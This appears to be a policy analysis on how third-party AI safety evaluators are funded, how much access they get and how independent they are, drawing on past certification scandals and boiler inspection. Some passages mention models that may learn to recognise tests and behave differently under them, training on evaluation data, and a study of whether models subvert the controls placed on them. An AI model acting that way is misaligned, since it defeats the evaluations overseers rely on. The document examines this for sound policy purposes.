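Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluations instead of having AI companies pay evaluators directly. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

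Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

The sum looks sufficient, since Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even the most thorough audit would cost several million dollars a year. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to start the fund, and companies that contribute voluntarily can stop. A compulsory levy would be a more reliable source of money. California's November recommendations include a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would go to a public computing service called CalCompute,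 so the surcharge would make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent.

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund also would not guarantee them access to companies' systems. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". METR refuses payment for its assessments but still needs that permission. An evaluator paid by a fund would be in the same position unless the company had to admit whomever the fund sent. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, with the same access as the companies' own safety staff and full editorial control. With several groups inside, a company would find it harder to punish one for a harsh report, and readers could compare their findings.

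Government testers don't need to win clients, but some may be unable to run tests themselves. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. The researchers found no record that it ran a model itself, but they relied on published documents, which may leave out some of the work. An institute that can't rerun a test can't easily check or dispute the result.

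Adan and colleagues also looked at 12 African evaluation projects. They counted a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but counted free computing credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face inquiry was a form of dependence, even though OpenAI did not pay METR.

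Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. A mixed system might work better. Private teams could do most assessments, while a government institute with its own computers and a legal right of entry repeated a random sample of them.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

California does not yet require AI evaluators to register, so it has no official count of them. The state's registry will eventually provide one, although it may leave out organisations that only test what models can do. In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie described many assessors as relatively small, and so at risk of depending financially on the AI companies they evaluate. Charitable funding had helped, but they considered it unpredictable and too limited to support a large profession. METR's recent fundraising shows that a well-known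 evaluator can now raise much more, but it is little evidence of what others can raise.

Apollo's project at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the staff needed. Six people will spend four months, or two person-years, on one question, whether models subvert the controls on them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four broad kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction. If each took as much effort as Apollo's project, one company would need about eight full-time evaluators for a year, and ten companies about 80. The true number could be several times higher, because each category contains many questions like Apollo's.

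Eighty people would be a tiny profession compared with accounting, and AI companies could easily afford them, but finding them would be harder. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues call for experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety. Evaluators also need to understand the newest models, and the people who do can often find work at the companies that build them.

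Registration fees could discourage small evaluators. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected California's registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and the state recovered $5 million from them, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a university group or a new non-profit might decide not to register. The estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, and the state could charge less and cover the difference from general taxation.

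## Which of these failures would carry over to AI evaluators

Many of the rules proposed for AI evaluators come from older certification schemes and could have the same weaknesses. The table lists what went wrong in six of the earlier cases. "Documented" means an inquiry, a court ruling or technical evidence shows that the cause contributed to a false pass or kept it hidden. "Alleged" means that critics blame the cause, or that it was present, but nobody has shown that it made a difference. A dash means the evidence is missing or points to a different cause.

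| Cause | Voting machines | PIN terminals | Infineon chips | PIP implants | Grenfell cladding | Volkswagen diesels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard missed the flaw | Documented in part | Alleged | – | Documented | Alleged | Documented |
| Limited access | – | – | Alleged (2017 flaw) | – | Documented (BBA) | – |
| Client-pays arrangement | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | – |
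| Product altered or disguised for the test | – | – | – | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Change after certification | – | – | – | Documented | Documented | – |
| Secrecy | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | – |
| No penalty for a false pass | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | – |
| Lack of skill | Documented | – | – | – | Documented | – |

Limited access is a documented cause of failure only in the Grenfell case, where Arconic withheld a damaging fire test from the certifier, the BBA. Most of these testers had source code, products or inspection rights, so the cases mainly show how testers fail despite good access. They provide little evidence about how limited access affects testing.

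The claim that client payment caused these failures is also mostly an allegation. The Gujarat trial is better evidence than any of the scandals, but it changed several of the auditors' terms at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid them.

### Standards that expire and models that change

An inadequate standard will probably cause more trouble for AI than it did for most of these products. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient a year later. In less than a year, ChatGPT's underlying model changed and it gained image features. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began combining several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to the paper, no developer's internal audit had tested for that use.

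AI testing has already had at least one serious omission. NIST regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems, but Raji and colleagues report that before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed for years that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Having no fixed standard could also help, since evaluators can investigate whatever looks dangerous. The voting-machine labs used their standard as a reason not to look further, and Raji and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly detailed accounting rules encourage box-ticking. But the same freedom lets a company and its evaluator agree on an easy question, and most readers of the evaluation won't know which tests a stricter evaluator would have added.

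Changes after certification are also a bigger problem for AI because companies may alter a model or the software around it within weeks. Brundage and colleagues describe updates that arrived during an evaluation and invalidated its earlier results. Some providers also switched to weaker versions of a model when their servers were overloaded, without telling the tester.

Retesting a model can take little work, however. An evaluator can put the same thousand questions to each new version overnight, whereas TÜV Rheinland would have had to cut open implants. A tool called stampr-AI also checks whether the model behind a public interface has changed. For anything an automated test can measure, an AI certificate should be easier to keep up to date than one for implants or foam. Automated checks don't help with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which require people to weigh written evidence,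 or with models that only the company can use.

### Products that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer can't promise that its model doesn't. Test recognition could therefore be a stronger cause of failure for AI than for any of the earlier products.

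A developer can also spoil a test by training a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. Such access can distort results even if the company doesn't train on the questions, presumably because it can favour versions of its model that score well.

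This may be too pessimistic, since the evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Evaluators may also have a remedy that car regulators lacked, which is to sample records of how customers use a model instead of running a test that the model might recognise. AI companies often already have these records, whereas the West Virginia team had to drive around California to learn how cars performed in ordinary use. Privacy is an obstacle, and Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes customer data, but records of a company's own staff using its models would raise fewer concerns.

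### Evaluators who take no money

Direct payment from the companies being tested is less likely to cause these failures at evaluators such as METR and Transluce, which refuse it. By contrast, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues.

AI evaluators depend more heavily on a few companies. An evaluator shut out by a leading developer loses a large part of its field, even if that developer wasn't paying it. Evaluators are also tiny compared with the developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21–50 staff and Apollo Research about 15–20, and that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most capable AI.

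Some evaluators are more vulnerable than others to pressure from the companies they assess. A commenter on Buck's post compared AI assessors to Arthur Andersen, and Buck replied that Redwood Research could survive losing its official relationships with AI companies. METR's recent fundraising gives it some protection too, and a company that excluded METR after a harsh report would attract attention. A new commercial evaluator with two clients has neither advantage. For the profession as a whole, the pressure is probably about as strong as in ordinary arrangements where the client pays, but it comes more from the need for access than from fees.

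Refusing payment also doesn't prevent an evaluator from growing too close to a company. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Embedded evaluators could become lenient in the same way, even if they are unpaid.

The lack of a penalty for a false pass is probably about as serious for AI as it was in the earlier cases. California's new laws create no new liability for false passes. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might also struggle to prove which model the attacker used and what its evaluator should have found, whereas PIP's patients could show who made their implants. But outsiders may discover an evaluator's mistakes sooner. METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring looked doubtful within weeks, while the timing leak in Infineon's chips went unnoticed for more than 14 years. Early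 exposure could damage a small evaluator's reputation badly enough to act as a penalty.

### Access, secrecy and skill

Limited access is much more likely to cause false passes in AI than it was in the earlier cases. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that every one gave auditors some way to see confidential information. They consider lack of access the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. Four years later, Brundage and colleagues still found access poor, though embedding has since improved access at two companies.

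Outsiders found several of the flaws in the table, including ROCA and those in the PIN terminals, with very little access. Finding a flaw takes less access than ruling one out, so these cases don't show that access matters less than persistence. The researchers could also obtain the products or their output, while nobody outside an AI company can buy a model it uses only internally.

Secrecy should harm the evaluation of public models less than it harmed the evaluation of voting machines, because any researcher can query a model that a company sells. Raji and colleagues credit repeated outside audits with revealing that Facebook's job and housing adverts still discriminated against minority users after the company said it would stop. But such work can be legally risky. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising system received a cease-and-desist order, and the face-recognition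 company Clearview AI subpoenaed outside watchdogs. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

For internal models, secrecy remains about as serious a problem as before. Critics could give a company a low score for whatever it doesn't disclose, but Buck points out that this can make the ratings less credible to the company's staff. Some Google DeepMind staff took the website AI Lab Watch's ratings less seriously after it rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little.

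Lack of skill is probably a weaker cause for now. The leading AI evaluators specialise in looking for unexpected behaviour, as the chip labs did, so they are better prepared than Ciber was. That could change if new laws create demand for audits faster than people can learn to do them. Brundage and colleagues are somewhat reassured by consumer-product testing, where demand eventually produced qualified labs, but those labs developed their methods over decades.

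Training can speed this up. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

### What scandals leave out

These cases show how labs fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because a disaster can lead to an inquiry and years of headlines, while a successful test may leave only a confidential report. Brundage and colleagues report that Underwriters Laboratories' safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year. If one in a million of those had a serious flaw, that would be 22,000 false passes a year, so even a lab with an excellent record could have a long list of scandals.

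Selection also affects which causes appear in the table. Courts and public inquiries can obtain internal documents, so conflicts of interest and deception are better documented at Grenfell and PIP than at the chip labs. A dash may only mean that nobody with legal powers has investigated. Some false passes never come to light, which creates a bias in the other direction. Infineon's chips, for example, would have counted as a success until 2017.

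In a few studies, investigators reduced this problem by choosing what to test before they knew the result. The best example is Gujarat's random back-checks, and others are the Cambridge study of popular PIN terminals and California's review of voting machines. All three found serious false passes, but officials in Gujarat and California already had reasons to distrust the earlier testing. None of the three can provide a failure rate for certification in general.

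### Boiler inspection

Boiler inspection is a good place to look for a success, because the inspector's employer often had to pay if the boiler exploded.

High-pressure steam boilers spread through British industry in the early nineteenth century, and many of their users didn't understand them. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes people putting bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath at least four floors of workers. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths rose from 209 to 710. More boilers and better records explain part of the increase, but Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the use of steam power.

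In 1854 the Manchester Steam Users' Association began sending engineers to inspect its members' boilers, and it backed their work with a guarantee, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. American insurers still do something similar. Cincinnati Financial, one of them, explains that insurers' employees carry out legally required inspections, usually at no charge to the boiler's owner, and that a public authority keeps the results and issues the certificate. An insurer that overlooks a dangerous boiler may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a direct incentive to inspect carefully that the labs in the table lacked.

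The evidence that inspection prevented boiler explosions is thin. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from the insurance industry, claims that inspection reduced insurers' losses. It reproduces a list of defects that inspectors found in 1915, including 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale. But insurers had an interest in promoting inspection, and the list doesn't show how many of these boilers would have exploded. In 1881 Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 American boilers had exploded the previous year, killing 259 people. To judge inspection from such figures, we would also need to know how many boilers were in use and how many of them had been inspected.

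Britain's trade minister, J. Bryce, estimated in the House of Commons in June 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871 (Hansard). He had no reliable count of boilers and assumed there were 150,000 to 200,000. A parliamentary committee had opposed compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it thought many explosions had causes that periodic inspection could not prevent. An inspector might notice a corroded plate but couldn't stop someone from putting bricks on the safety valve the next day. AI evaluators face a similar limit when a company changes its safeguards after the evaluation.

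A convincing study would compare how often similar inspected and uninspected boilers exploded. Without one, the history shows that insurers can organise inspection on a large scale, but not how many lives inspection saved.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be natural employers for AI auditors, because they have a strong financial reason to measure risk accurately. However, some insurers exclude harm from AI, since the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. Boiler insurers had dozens of explosions a year to learn from. AI insurers might learn from frequent small losses, such as errors in a customer's software, but those would be of little use for estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

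### Electrical goods, aircraft and audits

For electrical goods, most of the available evidence is about products that nobody certified. In 2022 the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, collected 120 electrical consumer products in seven European countries. All had the CE mark based on the manufacturer's own assessment. Nemko, a testing company, reports that accredited labs found 85 of them (71%) did not comply with the relevant standards.

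This fits awkwardly with Brundage and colleagues' view that CE marking shows how self-declaration can work well alongside outside assessment. But it doesn't prove that independent certification works, because the survey figures don't include certified products for comparison. The testing industry also benefits if customers conclude that self-declared products are unsafe.

Commercial aviation has a much better record, which Brundage and colleagues call exceptional. Aircraft need official approval, but the industry also has compulsory accident reporting, government-funded safety research and the threat of criminal charges, so nobody can attribute the whole record to certification. The same system let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself.

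The evidence of success is better for schemes that check the auditors, as the Gujarat trial did. Raji and colleagues also cite a study that found PCAOB inspections improved financial audits by prompting weaker firms to leave the market. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor yet.

### Different lessons from the same industries

Researchers who compare AI with other industries disagree about what to copy. Raji and colleagues want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the work. They would also let public interest groups, law firms and journalists qualify as auditors. Brundage and colleagues share the concern about payment but think there is too little evidence to recommend a particular model. They want mainly private auditors under public supervision.

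Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, and concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most black-box testing and reviews of company governance to private firms. Raji and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, doubt that governments have the capacity to do this testing. Stein and colleagues accept that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Few governments have built such a team, but Britain's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, suggests that it can be done.

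None of these comparisons is conclusive. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were more involved where risks were severe and information was sensitive, but did not measure whether this improved the audits. Raji and colleagues call their survey selective and incomplete, and suggest that access may matter only when auditors are also independent. The PIP case fits that suggestion, but the Infineon timing leak points to a different problem. Labs with the source code missed the leak, and nobody has shown that they were lenient.
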